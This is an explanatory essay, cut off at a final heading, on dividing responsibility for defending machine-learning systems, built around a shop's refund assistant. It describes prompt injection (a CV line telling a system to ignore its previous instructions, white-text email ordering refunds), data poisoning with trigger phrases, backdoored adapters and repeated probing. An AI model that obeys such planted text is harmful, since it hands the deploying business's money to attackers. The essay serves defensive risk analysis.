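# Dividing responsibility for defending machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks

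## The parties, the attacks and the three tasks

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, learns to recognise junk from many sorted emails. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make the system fail, misbehave or leak information by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself.

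In 2004, researchers showed that they could get messages past machine-learning spam filters, and attacks outside the laboratory followed. In the second half of 2020, the US identity-checking service ID.me found that people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently had made more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some with masks and some with deepfakes. The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, collects these and many other cases in a taxonomy.

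Deciding who should defend a system is hard because several organisations usually help build or run it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is more common with generative AI, which produces text or images, than with older systems that only classify or predict. One organisation often collects the data for a generative model, another trains the model, and others build and run applications on it.

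### The parties

A developer creates or adapts a model or an AI system. An application builder builds a product on someone else's model. A deployer puts a system into use and runs it. A validator checks a defence that it did not build, and may be inside or outside the organisation that built it.

For example, an online shop might use an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A software firm built the assistant on another company's language model (a model that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), and an outside firm tested the assistant. The model company is a developer, the shop is the deployer and the testing firm is a validator. The software firm is an application builder, which makes it the assistant's developer in relation to the shop and a downstream user in relation to the model company.

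One firm can hold several of these roles. If the shop trains the model further on its own old correspondence, it also becomes a developer, at least for the part it has changed. A bank that trains its own fraud detector, runs it and has a separate internal team attack it is developer, deployer and validator at once. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of research on machine-learning governance, also allow one party to hold several roles. Their list includes a data collector, a model builder, an end user and a regulator, but it centers on a "model owner" who both creates the model and deploys it. ThatLabel fits the bank, but in the shop's case it would combine two companies that may never have had any contact.

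The roles also belong to organisations, whereas *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) pairs points of attack with professions such as network security. Legal and technical documents use different names for these roles. A "provider" in the EU's AI Act is usually a developer, and the "System Operator" in the security standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is a deployer.

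### The attacks

Attackers can strike at the training stage, when the model learns from data, or at the deployment stage, when people use it.

In an evasion attack, which happens at the deployment stage, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign, though any driver still sees a stop sign. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which small change to the input will do the most damage. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has a harder job, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also work out the change on a substitute model and then use it on the target, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Researchers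 examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

Poisoning happens at the training stage, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. The filter kept learning from incoming mail, so anyone with an email account could contribute to its training data without breaking into Google. The shop would be exposed in the same way if the software firm retrained the assistant every month on customers' messages. Attackers can also poison the web data used to train large models. Publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and an attacker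 who buys some of the listed domains can then change the content there.

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. Planting a backdoor is an attack on training, while triggering it is an attack on the deployed system, possibly years later and in another company's product. An attacker can also offer others a ready-made model that contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite findings that such backdoors can survive both further training by the firm that adopts the model and extra safety training. A software firm could therefore adapt such a model in good faith and pass the backdoor on to a shop.

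In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain a deployed model or details of how it works. A competitor might open an account with a paid prediction service, submit many queries and use the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. Researchers have also recovered one layer of commercial language models using only queries. The loss is partly commercial, but extraction is also often preparation for another attack, because an attacker with a copy can plan an evasion attack with full knowledge of the model's internals.

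Prompt injection, which also belongs to the deployment stage, is text written by an attacker that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system complies. The attack is direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when, as with the CV, an outsider plants the text in material that the system will later process. Researchers have shown that text injected through an email can make an email assistant forward private messages to an attacker or send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's address book.

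All of these attacks exploit the learned part of the system. Vassilev and colleagues leave more familiar computer crimes, such as stealing a shop employee's password, to traditional cybersecurity. A defender has to deal with both, because the shop loses the refund either way.

### Implementing, validating and justifying

The phrase "responsible for defence" can refer to three tasks. Implementing a defence means building it, switching it on and keeping it running. Validating it means producing evidence that it works against someone trying to beat it. Justifying it means showing that the attack is likely enough, and the damage bad enough, to make the defence worthwhile.

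A rule might hold every refund above €50 until a member of staff approves it. The software firm implements the rule by writing it into the assistant. The testing firm validates it by sending hostile emails, including some that ask for ten refunds of €49. Somebody has to justify it by weighing the likely losses from fraud against the staff's time and the annoyance of honest customers who must wait. Implementing the rule requires access to the code, validating it requires skill at attacking, and justifying it requires figures from the shop's accounts.

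Doing one of these tasks well is poor evidence that anybody has done the others. The record on validation is discouraging. Vassilev and colleagues describe a field in which researchers repeatedly tested defences against weak attacks and published them, and others then broke them. One team got past 13 published defences by designing each attack around the defence it had to beat. The people who proposed those defences had implemented them competently enough, but had not done enough of the slow work of trying to defeat them.

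Justification is easier to overlook because a defence that works seems to need no further argument, but defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and takes a lot of computation. A defence can also stop a system from doing the job it was built for. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on a proposal to counter prompt injection by limiting a model, while it handles someone's text, to the powers that person has. Its author conceded that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under such a rule, the shop's assistant could still read a customer's complaint but could not issue the refund.

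*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) uses game theory to define more exactly the difference between a defence that works and one that is worth having. In its model, the defender chooses a defence first, and the attacker's best reply then depends on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. At the break-even rate, the expected payout from an attempt is zero. Above that rate the attacker's best reply is always to attack, and below it never to attack. Suppose a fraudster breaks even when 5% of hostile emails succeed. A filter that cuts the success rate from 40% to 10% prevents three quarters of the thefts for a given number of emails, but the fraudster can still expect to profit. A filter that cuts the rate to 4% removes the motive. Real fraudsters will not know their odds this precisely, but the example shows why a test result cannot settle whether to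 buy the defence. The break-even rate depends on how much a successful fraud pays, and a tester who measures only success rates does not learn that.

A general standard can't settle how much risk the shop should accept either. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk because, they say, it depends on the application. Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate model owners, who claim to have managed a risk, from regulators, who audit the claim, which is close to the distinction between implementing and validating. However, they assume that society has already set the norms for trading off risk and benefit. The shop has no such norm for refunds, so it will have to decide for itself.

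All three tasks can go undone without anyone being especially careless. Suppose the model company trains its model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, and announces the improvement. The software firm treats this as the defence against prompt injection and leaves out the €50 rule. It hires the testing firm to check the assistant's replies for rude or false statements, but leaves hostile emails out of the test plan because it believes the model company has tested for them. The model company did test for them, but on a model that could not pay out money. The shop receives a clean test report and assumes that the software firm weighed the risk of fraud, though the software firm had little basis for doing so because it has never seen the shop's refund figures. Then a customer sends a complaint with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to refund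 every order on the account, and the assistant does so.

The testing firm's report and the model company's announcement were both accurate. The missing estimate of losses probably did the most harm, because without it nobody at the software firm had a reason to pay for the rule or for a wider test.

### Why a vendor's patch is not enough

When ordinary software has a flaw, the vendor usually corrects the code and issues an update, and customers install it. This division of responsibility works best when a correction removes the flaw completely, as it can with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. If a programmer sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, the database will never treat the input as a command.

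David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix of this sort. A language model receives the application's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the two. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but it does not create that distinction. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its authority, and he expects some risk to remain whatever product a company buys.

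The other attacks are also hard to patch, for different reasons. A model that withstands evasion better tends to be less accurate, so developers have to choose which errors to accept. The only certain way to remove the influence of poisoned records is to retrain the model without them, either from scratch or from an earlier saved version. A backdoor is stored in the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Defence is still useful, because the result does not establish how much effort it takes to find such a prompt, and many attackers will give up if it takes a lot. But a vendor who has made a behaviour rarer should not claim to have eliminated it.

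None of this excuses the model company. It may be the only party able to change the weights, and an improvement to a widely used model, like a weakness in one, can reach every product built on it. But the company cannot judge the harm an attack would do, which depends on what the model is used for. If the shop used the model only to summarise emails for its staff, the white text would produce a misleading summary, which an employee might well notice. If the model can issue refunds, the same email makes it give money away. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model controls, and the software firm and the shop chose those tools. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The model company cannot make that decision for them by updating the model.

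## Tracing each attack to the party that controls its point of entry

If no single company can patch an attack away, one way to work out what each can do about it is to find where the attacker gets in and who controls that point. Kishor Datta Gupta and Dipankar Dasgupta of the University of Memphis tried this in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, a short paper for a workshop at a 2021 machine-learning conference. It appears to be the first paper directly about who should implement, validate and justify defences against adversarial attacks.

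### Six points of attack

Gupta and Dasgupta follow the data into and out of a deployed model. An attacker can alter a physical object before any sensor records it, as with the stickers on a stop sign, or tamper with the sensor itself, for instance with a patterned sticker on a camera lens. Someone who controls the network connection can change the data on its way to the model or the result on its way back, and someone who has broken into the server can do the same there. A backdoor gets into the model before anyone installs it. An attacker can also send many test inputs to learn where the model switches from one answer to another. Gupta and Dasgupta call this an "adaptive attack", but that term usually means an attack designed to beat a particular defence, so the table below calls it repeated probing.

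| Point of attack | Defence | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Preprocessing (cleaning the input before the model receives it) | System and software developers |
| Sensor or other input/output device | Testing and reliability work | Operations engineers (DevOps, AIOps, MLOps) |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security |
| Host system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security |
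| The model itself | Formal methods (mathematical proofs about behaviour) | Data or machine-learning scientists |
| Repeated probing | Dynamic and active learning (continual updating of the model) | Data or machine-learning scientists, with network staff |

Two of the six rows go to ordinary IT security because an attacker who controls the server can change the model's answer directly and has little need for carefully calculated noise. Keeping intruders out therefore matters more in these cases than making the model robust.

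The table does not always match the text around it. In the text, Gupta and Dasgupta make specialists in hardware and firmware responsible for tampered sensors. For backdoors, they recommend extensive, regular testing and comparison with other AI systems in the text, but list only formal methods in the table. They consider backdoors the most worrying of the numbered points, which makes the unclear advice more of a problem. However, they presented the paper as the start of a discussion.

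### What the table leaves out

Gupta and Dasgupta set poisoning aside because it happens during training and so is not an attack on a deployed system. That makes sense for a model trained only once, but many systems keep learning from use, as Gmail's spam filter did. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which hostile material collected by a running application can end up in the next round of training data.

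Gupta and Dasgupta also treat the model as a black box, which groups together everyone who helped make it. Batzolis and colleagues divide the life of a language-model system into 32 stages, starting a new one whenever the possible attackers, the material exposed to them or their means of access change. For example, they separate training on sample answers from training on people's preferences between answers, because different people supply the data for each and could corrupt it in different ways. They synthesized the scheme from earlier literature and have not tested whether it helps stop attacks, but it makes it easier to ask who had access to what.

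A bigger difficulty for the shop is that the 2021 table lists professions, as if everyone worked for the same employer. A data scientist at the model company can retrain the language model, but one at the shop cannot. If the row for physical input lists "software developers", the model company and the software firm can each reasonably assume that it means the other's staff. Later documents, including ETSI's security standard, assign duties to organisations instead.

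The table also does not name a validator. It lists testing as a defence that operations engineers carry out, while in the text data scientists test the model for backdoors. Nobody is responsible for checking a defence that somebody else built, even though the paper's opening question was partly about validation.

### Why the physical-noise argument does not cover text

Gupta and Dasgupta concluded that adversarial attacks were "not yet a considerable threat" and required little beyond standard security practice, though they expected this to change. They reasoned mostly from images. A researcher can often fool an image classifier by changing each pixel very slightly. To use the same method on a real object, an attacker has to print the altered picture and have a camera photograph it, and the printer, the lighting and the viewing angle change the pixels too. In several experiments, these further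 changes removed much of the effect, and sometimes all of it. Gupta and Dasgupta add that common filters easily detect noise strong enough to survive them.

This is partly right for images. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a memory of signs and their positions, so briefly fooling the camera may not be enough.

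Attackers can also make visible changes instead of adding subtle noise. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass as someone else, and sign attacks designed to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a man in New Jersey had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

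The words an attacker types in an email reach a language model more or less unchanged, because there is no camera in between to distort them. Converting a formatted email to plain text may remove the white colouring that hid an instruction from the staff, but it can leave the words in place. Rewording the email may not help either, because the attack depends on the instruction's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps.

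*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of language models sold as online services, reports that filters for improbable text catch computer-optimised attack strings but miss fluent ones. An honest customer might write the same words as a fluent attack, such as "Please refund all my orders".

Gupta and Dasgupta's point about intruders doesn't apply here either. They reasoned that someone who already controls the network or server can do worse than add noise, but a person who emails the shop doesn't control any part of its systems. The shop publishes its address so that strangers will write to it.

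### From professions to companies

A useful starting point for dividing the work between companies is what an attacker must control. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list training data, the model, outside material that the model reads while running, and the ability to query the model. The next step is to find the company that can grant or refuse that control. That company may not be the one best able to prevent harm, so the analysis must also trace the attack through to the harm it causes.

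Google's *Secure AI Framework* is a scheme of this kind. It distinguishes model creators, who train or fine-tune models, from model consumers, who use models to build products. Google's *Risks* states which of them can reduce each risk. It assigns poisoning, and tampering with a model's source code or weights, to creators. It assigns insecure plug-ins, the copying of a model through repeated queries and "rogue actions" (unintended actions by an AI agent) to consumers. Prompt injection and evasion are assigned to both. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* also lists where each risk enters, where it can be noticed and where it can be reduced.

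Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish the provider, which runs the model, the systems that serve it and the interface through which others reach it, from the developer, which runs the application that puts the prompt together. They examined 50 published defences and found that developers or their customers could deploy 20 without the provider's help, while the other 30 needed the provider. This count doesn't measure how well the defences work, but it indicates that a software firm has options even when it cannot change the model.

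Neither scheme has a separate category for the shop, which bought a finished product and bears the consequences of its mistakes. Google calls the party that builds the application a consumer, while Zhou and colleagues call the party that builds and operates it a developer. Here, the software firm and the shop share those jobs.

In the running example, an email arrives in the shop's mailbox and passes through several companies' systems within a few seconds. The software firm wrote the assistant, and the shop connected it to the shop's mailbox and payment system. The assistant combines the email's text with standing instructions and the customer's order history, then sends it all to the model company's servers through an account that the software firm holds for all its customers. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to use the refund tool. If it returns a refund request,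 the assistant's code calls the payment system and the money leaves the shop's account. The testing firm plays no part in handling the email. It had a copy of the assistant for two weeks before launch and saw only what its contract covered.

### Poisoned training data

Suppose an attacker wants a model to trust any email that contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker publishes web pages designed to teach it this and waits for the model company to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even though the largest training dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The models tested had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns). Some models are far bigger, and the result may not hold for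 them, but a model company would be unwise to rely on the volume of ordinary text to dilute an attack.

Only the model company and its data suppliers can inspect the pages before training, and Vassilev and colleagues say that detecting poison in a large body of text may be very difficult. One fairly simple check is for the publisher of a dataset to release a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each page, so that the model company can reject any page that no longer matches. This catches changes made by an attacker who later buys a web domain and alters its pages, but it doesn't catch pages that were already poisoned when the publisher hashed them.

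The software firm and the shop see neither the pages nor the model's weights. The testing firm can send the assistant any email, but it would have to guess the phrase. The shop is the most likely to bear the loss if the attack works, and it cannot foresee the attack.

The situation is different if the software firm fine-tunes a model on the shop's correspondence every month. A fraudster might buy cheap items for a while, complain about real defects and put the same odd phrase in every complaint. Staff grant the refunds because the complaints are genuine, and the model may learn to associate the phrase with refunds. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in the same way during fine-tuning.

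Here the shop holds the emails, including the poisoned ones, and the software firm chooses which to train on, so either could notice the phrase. Either could also make the attack harder by limiting how many emails one customer contributes. If the model company offers the fine-tuning as a service, it receives the emails too, but it cannot tell which refunds the shop would later regret. Under Google's definition, fine-tuning makes the software firm a model creator, with a creator's duty to keep poisoned data out.

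### A backdoored component

The software firm might save money by using a small free model to sort incoming mail before the large model reads it. The firm downloads the small model from a public site, along with an adapter, a file of extra weights that adjusts the model to retail language. The attacker made the adapter so that the sorter labels any email mentioning a certain product code as already approved by staff.

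Checking that the small model is genuine would not reveal this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without touching the original weights. Downloaded files may also carry ordinary malicious code. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that run code when someone loads them. The operator of such a site can scan files for hostile code, but a backdoor in the weights is much harder to recognise.

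The software firm chose the adapter and has the file, so it has the best chance of stopping the attack. The model company never receives the file. The testing firm may not know that the sorter exists unless the software firm lists its components, and even then it would have to try the right product code. A component that was clean during the two-week test could also become malicious afterwards, because, as Batzolis and colleagues note, updates often spread automatically without review.

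Google's categories are less helpful for this attack. Google makes creators responsible for preventing model tampering and consumers responsible for insecure plug-ins. The creator of this adapter is the attacker, so in practice the firm that picked it bears the whole duty of care. That firm is not always the software firm. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that embeds another company's chatbot, which turns out to be compromised and can access logged-in customers' details and conversations. If the shop added such a chatbot itself, the software firm might never hear of it.

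Research offers the software firm little specific help. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed targets a supply-chain attacker, though their collection is not exhaustive. Batzolis and colleagues argue that controls added at deployment can seldom repair an already compromised model. The shop can still limit its losses by capping refunds, but it would be working around a fault it cannot see. An older version of the AI security guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, similarly warns that buyers of ready-made models still suffer from manipulated behaviour even if the maker takes the blame.

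### An instruction in an email

An attacker needs only the shop's address to send the white-text complaint described earlier. The shop receives the message first, but the normal display hides the instruction, though an employee who opened the raw file would see it. The shop also bought the assistant so that its staff would not have to read every message.

The software firm's code handles the email next. It takes the standing instructions from one place and the email from another, so it can identify which words came from the customer. Once the code joins the two, that information is lost, and the model never receives it. Zhou and colleagues count the boundary between trusted and untrusted text as one of five in such a service, and the only one that current models have no mechanism to enforce.

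The model company can scan incoming text and train the model to resist such instructions. But it does not know the shop's refund policy, and a request for several refunds is not odd in itself.

If the model does ask for the refunds, the software firm's code can still stop them, because it has to carry out the request. The code can compare the refund with the order or apply the €50 rule without working out what the email was trying to do. The shop can also set a limit in its own payment system. This is why Google assigns prompt injection to creators and consumers together but leaves rogue actions to consumers alone. By Zhou and colleagues' classification, an application builder could deploy seven of the ten defences against planted content without the provider's cooperation.

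The 2021 table is mostly right about this attack. It assigns responsibility for altered inputs to software developers, and the software firm's developers are best placed to defend against them. The defence it proposes, preprocessing, is weak for the reasons given above. The testing firm can help only if its contract covers hostile emails.

Sometimes the victim is the software firm. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which the planted text contains decoy puzzles, which a model that reasons at length tries to solve. In one set of tests, this made the model up to 46 times slower without changing its final answer. If someone did this to the shop's assistant, the customer would get a sensible reply and the shop might notice only a delay. The software firm would pay for the extra tokens (words or pieces of words), because the model company charges it for each one.

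### Repeated probing

An attacker who does not know which wording will work can try many. If 200 slightly different requests for a refund reach the shop from a dozen addresses, the shop can most easily see the pattern, because all the requests are in its mailbox. The software firm can see them only if the assistant keeps logs and the shop shares them. The model company receives requests from all the software firm's customers under one account, and may not know who wrote which email. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends monitoring for such probing, and notes that the deployer or the platform may sometimes be better placed to do this, if someone has told them clearly what to monitor.

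However, the attacker can practise elsewhere. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested a publicly available assistant that helps programmers fix bugs. It gave detailed feedback even when an injected instruction failed, so an attacker could have refined the wording on their own project before trying it on a more valuable one. The shop's attacker could likewise set up a tiny online shop, subscribe to the same assistant and send it emails until one works. The real target would then receive only that email, so a limit on messages per customer would not stop the attack.

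The attacker may not need a subscription. Zhou and colleagues cite a technique that can identify which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy, after eight exchanges. The attacker can then open an account with the model company and practise on the same model, though without the software firm's instructions and checks.

Who can see the attacker's practice therefore depends on where it happens. The software firm can spot a strange new subscriber whose only customer keeps asking for refunds. The model company can spot suspicious use of an account it sold directly, but may not connect that account with any shop. The testing firm can imitate a patient attacker during its two weeks but sees nothing afterward. Gupta and Dasgupta suggest updating the model regularly so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. The shop cannot do this, and the language model changes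 only when the model company updates it. The software firm can change its own instructions and checks, and can have the assistant reveal less about why it refused a request.

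## Judging how severe an attack is and whether a defence is justified

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends partly on where an attack gets in and who controls that point. It also depends on how often attacks arrive, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. In the shop's case, no single company knows all three.

### The expected loss

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) defines a company's exposure to an attack as the attack's probability multiplied by its cost. The shop can calculate its expected monthly loss in the same way. All the figures for the shop in this section are invented.

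The shop receives 10,000 emails a month, and 0.1% of them, or ten, are malicious. If 5% of malicious emails get a refund out of the assistant, the shop suffers 0.5 successful attacks a month, or one every two months on average. Suppose the assistant can pay out at most €200 per email and every successful attacker takes the full amount:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × €200 = €100 a month

If the limit is €20,000, the same calculation gives €10,000 a month, although the model, the attack and the success rate have not changed.

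Losses also vary widely around the average. If each of the ten emails has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the shop loses nothing in about 60% of months. In about 9% of months, two or more attacks succeed, and at the higher limit the shop loses €40,000 or more. A large retailer could absorb that loss, but a small one might not be able to pay its suppliers.

The software firm can estimate the 5% success rate by sending hostile emails to its own assistant. The model company can estimate how often its model follows planted instructions, but not how often the software firm's checks then stop the refund. The testing firm can check either estimate, though measured rates tend to be lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Only the shop knows how many emails it receives and how much its payment system lets the assistant pay out. The shop can also change that limit at any time, and cutting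 it from €20,000 to €200 reduces the expected loss by 99% without any improvement to the model.

The share of malicious emails is the hardest figure to get, and the shop can only guess it before launch. After launch, it can check a random sample of emails. Raff and colleagues recommend this for any deployed model because it gives a probable upper limit on the rate of attacks. If staff examine 3,000 randomly chosen emails and find no attack, the shop can be about 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. Staff would have to read the raw files to catch hidden text.

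Even a good estimate of that share may become outdated, because a higher refund limit will probably attract more fraudsters. The €10,000 figure assumes that the share stays at 0.1% when the limit rises a hundredfold, so it is probably too low.

### What severity scales leave out

Security teams rank flaws on a severity scale more often than they estimate financial losses. The best-known scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), managed by the US non-profit FIRST, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the base score reflects how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, and whether it needs special privileges or a user's help. It also reflects the damage to the flawed system and to other systems connected to it. Threat and environmental components adjust the score for whether attackers have a working method and for the organisation that uses the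 software.

CVSS therefore already divides the work of judging severity. According to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, software vendors or security companies usually work out the base score, while the organisation that runs the software has to produce the environmental score. NIST provides a calculator with its public vulnerability database so that users can add their own environmental data. Rapid7 (2023), a security company that described version 4.0 before its final release, stressed that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk. If the software firm sends the shop a base score, the shop still has to work out the environmental score.

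CVSS suits the shop's problem poorly for two reasons. First, the base score doesn't account for a 5% success rate, because an ordinary software flaw usually works whenever the attacker meets its conditions. OWASP argues that assessors of AI agents (systems that plan and take actions through external tools) should consider probability instead, since the same input may trigger a flaw one time and not the next. Second, even a complete CVSS score is a number between 0 and 10, not an amount of money, so the shop can't subtract the price of a filter from it.

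OWASP has been developing a scale for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts from the CVSS base score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

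The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors, such as the agent's freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools and its memory across sessions. The threat multiplier is 0.5 for a theoretical attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 1 if attackers use it. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, a prompt injection gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The attack takes skill and does limited damage, so its base score is only 2.1 (low). The assistant's factors add up to 6.5, giving an uplift of 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and a final score of 7.1 (high). When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting what the agent can do, because patching the underlying flaw would change little.

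That advice is sensible, but the example also suggests that the scale gives high scores too readily. The assistant in it gets no points for tools, and the harm is that it gives wrong answers. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, seven are rated critical and three high. OWASP chose them to illustrate the most serious risks, but scores like these would give a team with ten similar findings little help in deciding which to fix first.

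AIVSS scores also change little in response to the changes that matter most to the shop. Suppose the refund attack has a base score of 6. The €50 rule might reduce the assistant's freedom to act from 1 point to 0.5, which would lower the final score by about 0.2. The assessor could also count the rule as partial mitigation and take off another 17%. Neither adjustment depends on whether the old limit was €200 or €20,000, although the rule saves far more money in the second case.

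The mitigation factor can matter more than all ten agent factors together. If an assessor judges the defences to be strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so even the maximum of 10 falls to 6.7, which is medium. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. It also tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate otherwise, so the software firm would need evidence from a validator to claim the lower score. OWASP warns against averaging scores or treating a one-point difference as a fixed amount of harm or money. The shop therefore cannot convert a score of 7.1 into an expected loss.

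Large vendors have their own severity scales. At Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide for sorting reports of security problems in machine learning, and the company's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced severity classes for flaws in its AI products. In its published classes, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click something. It rates evasion attacks with those effects the same way.

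By analogy, the white-text email would probably be Critical, since the assistant pays the refund before anyone at the shop reads the message. If a member of staff had to approve the refund, the email would probably be Important. A success rate alone would not show this difference. However, the classes do not include a success rate, number of attempts or amount of money, though Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Microsoft uses the classes to sort reports about its own products, and it cannot know what limit each customer has put on its payment system.

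The severity classes also depend on whose losses are counted. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same rating it gives to the theft of a user's data without any click by the user. That rating is reasonable for a company that spent heavily on training the model. The shop would lose little if a competitor copied the language model, unless the competitor then used the copy to prepare attacks on the shop.

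### What practitioners knew

Estimating any of these figures requires people who understand the attacks. Studies published between 2020 and 2023 found that many companies had no such people or had not made anyone responsible for the work.

For a study published in 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed leaders of security and machine-learning teams at 28 companies in 11 industries. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) summarises this study and two others. Most of the organisations in Kumar's study lacked tools to protect their models and wanted guidance. Practitioners interviewed by Lukas Bieringer and colleagues considered ordinary security threats more relevant than attacks on models, and some thought attacks on models were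 somebody else's responsibility. A quantitative study by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners' concern about attacks depended partly on what they already knew about machine-learning security. A low estimate of the risk may therefore partly reflect limited knowledge of the subject.

Mink and colleagues investigated why the defences were missing. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The interviews averaged 80 minutes. The recruitment notice did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. Nearly half the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Only one had tested a model for such weaknesses in advance, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

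Several participants tried to break their own models, and one offered colleagues "a treat" for breaking theirs. But these tests mostly used inputs that might cause accidental errors, such as negative or very large numbers, and were unlikely to reveal what a skilled attacker could find.

Some misunderstandings would have ruined an estimate of severity. One participant's company let customers query its models over a public interface, which can be all the access an attacker needs to create misleading inputs. The participant thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems, and so considered the danger small. Another participant, whose models used sensitive financial data, relied on the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. But clients could already query those models, and a dishonest client might have extracted data that way without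 breaking in.

Responsibility for security was just as unclear. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security", one participant said. Others assigned the problem to a security programmer, web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Data scientists often did not know how colleagues had collected the data, and one data engineer knew little about how the models would use it. If people inside one company could not put together a picture of an attack, the shop and its three suppliers are unlikely to do so unless someone makes it their job.

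Some of the resistance came from practical concerns rather than ignorance. Participants mentioned short deadlines, the high salaries of specialists and the loss of accuracy that some defences cause. One said a bank would refuse a less accurate model because the model's errors cost money. That objection is legitimate, but to weigh it the bank would also need to know how much attacks might cost.

Mink and colleagues studied what stood in the way of defences and did not try to measure how common each obstacle was. Their sample was small, young and mostly male, and freelancers may differ from permanent staff. The results cannot be used to estimate percentages for the whole industry or to describe companies in 2026. OWASP's instruction to assume weak mitigation suggests that the problem persists, because its stated reason is that defences for agents are often incomplete or untested. But that is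 OWASP's judgement, and it does not show whether practitioners know more than they did in 2023.

### The case for leaving a model undefended

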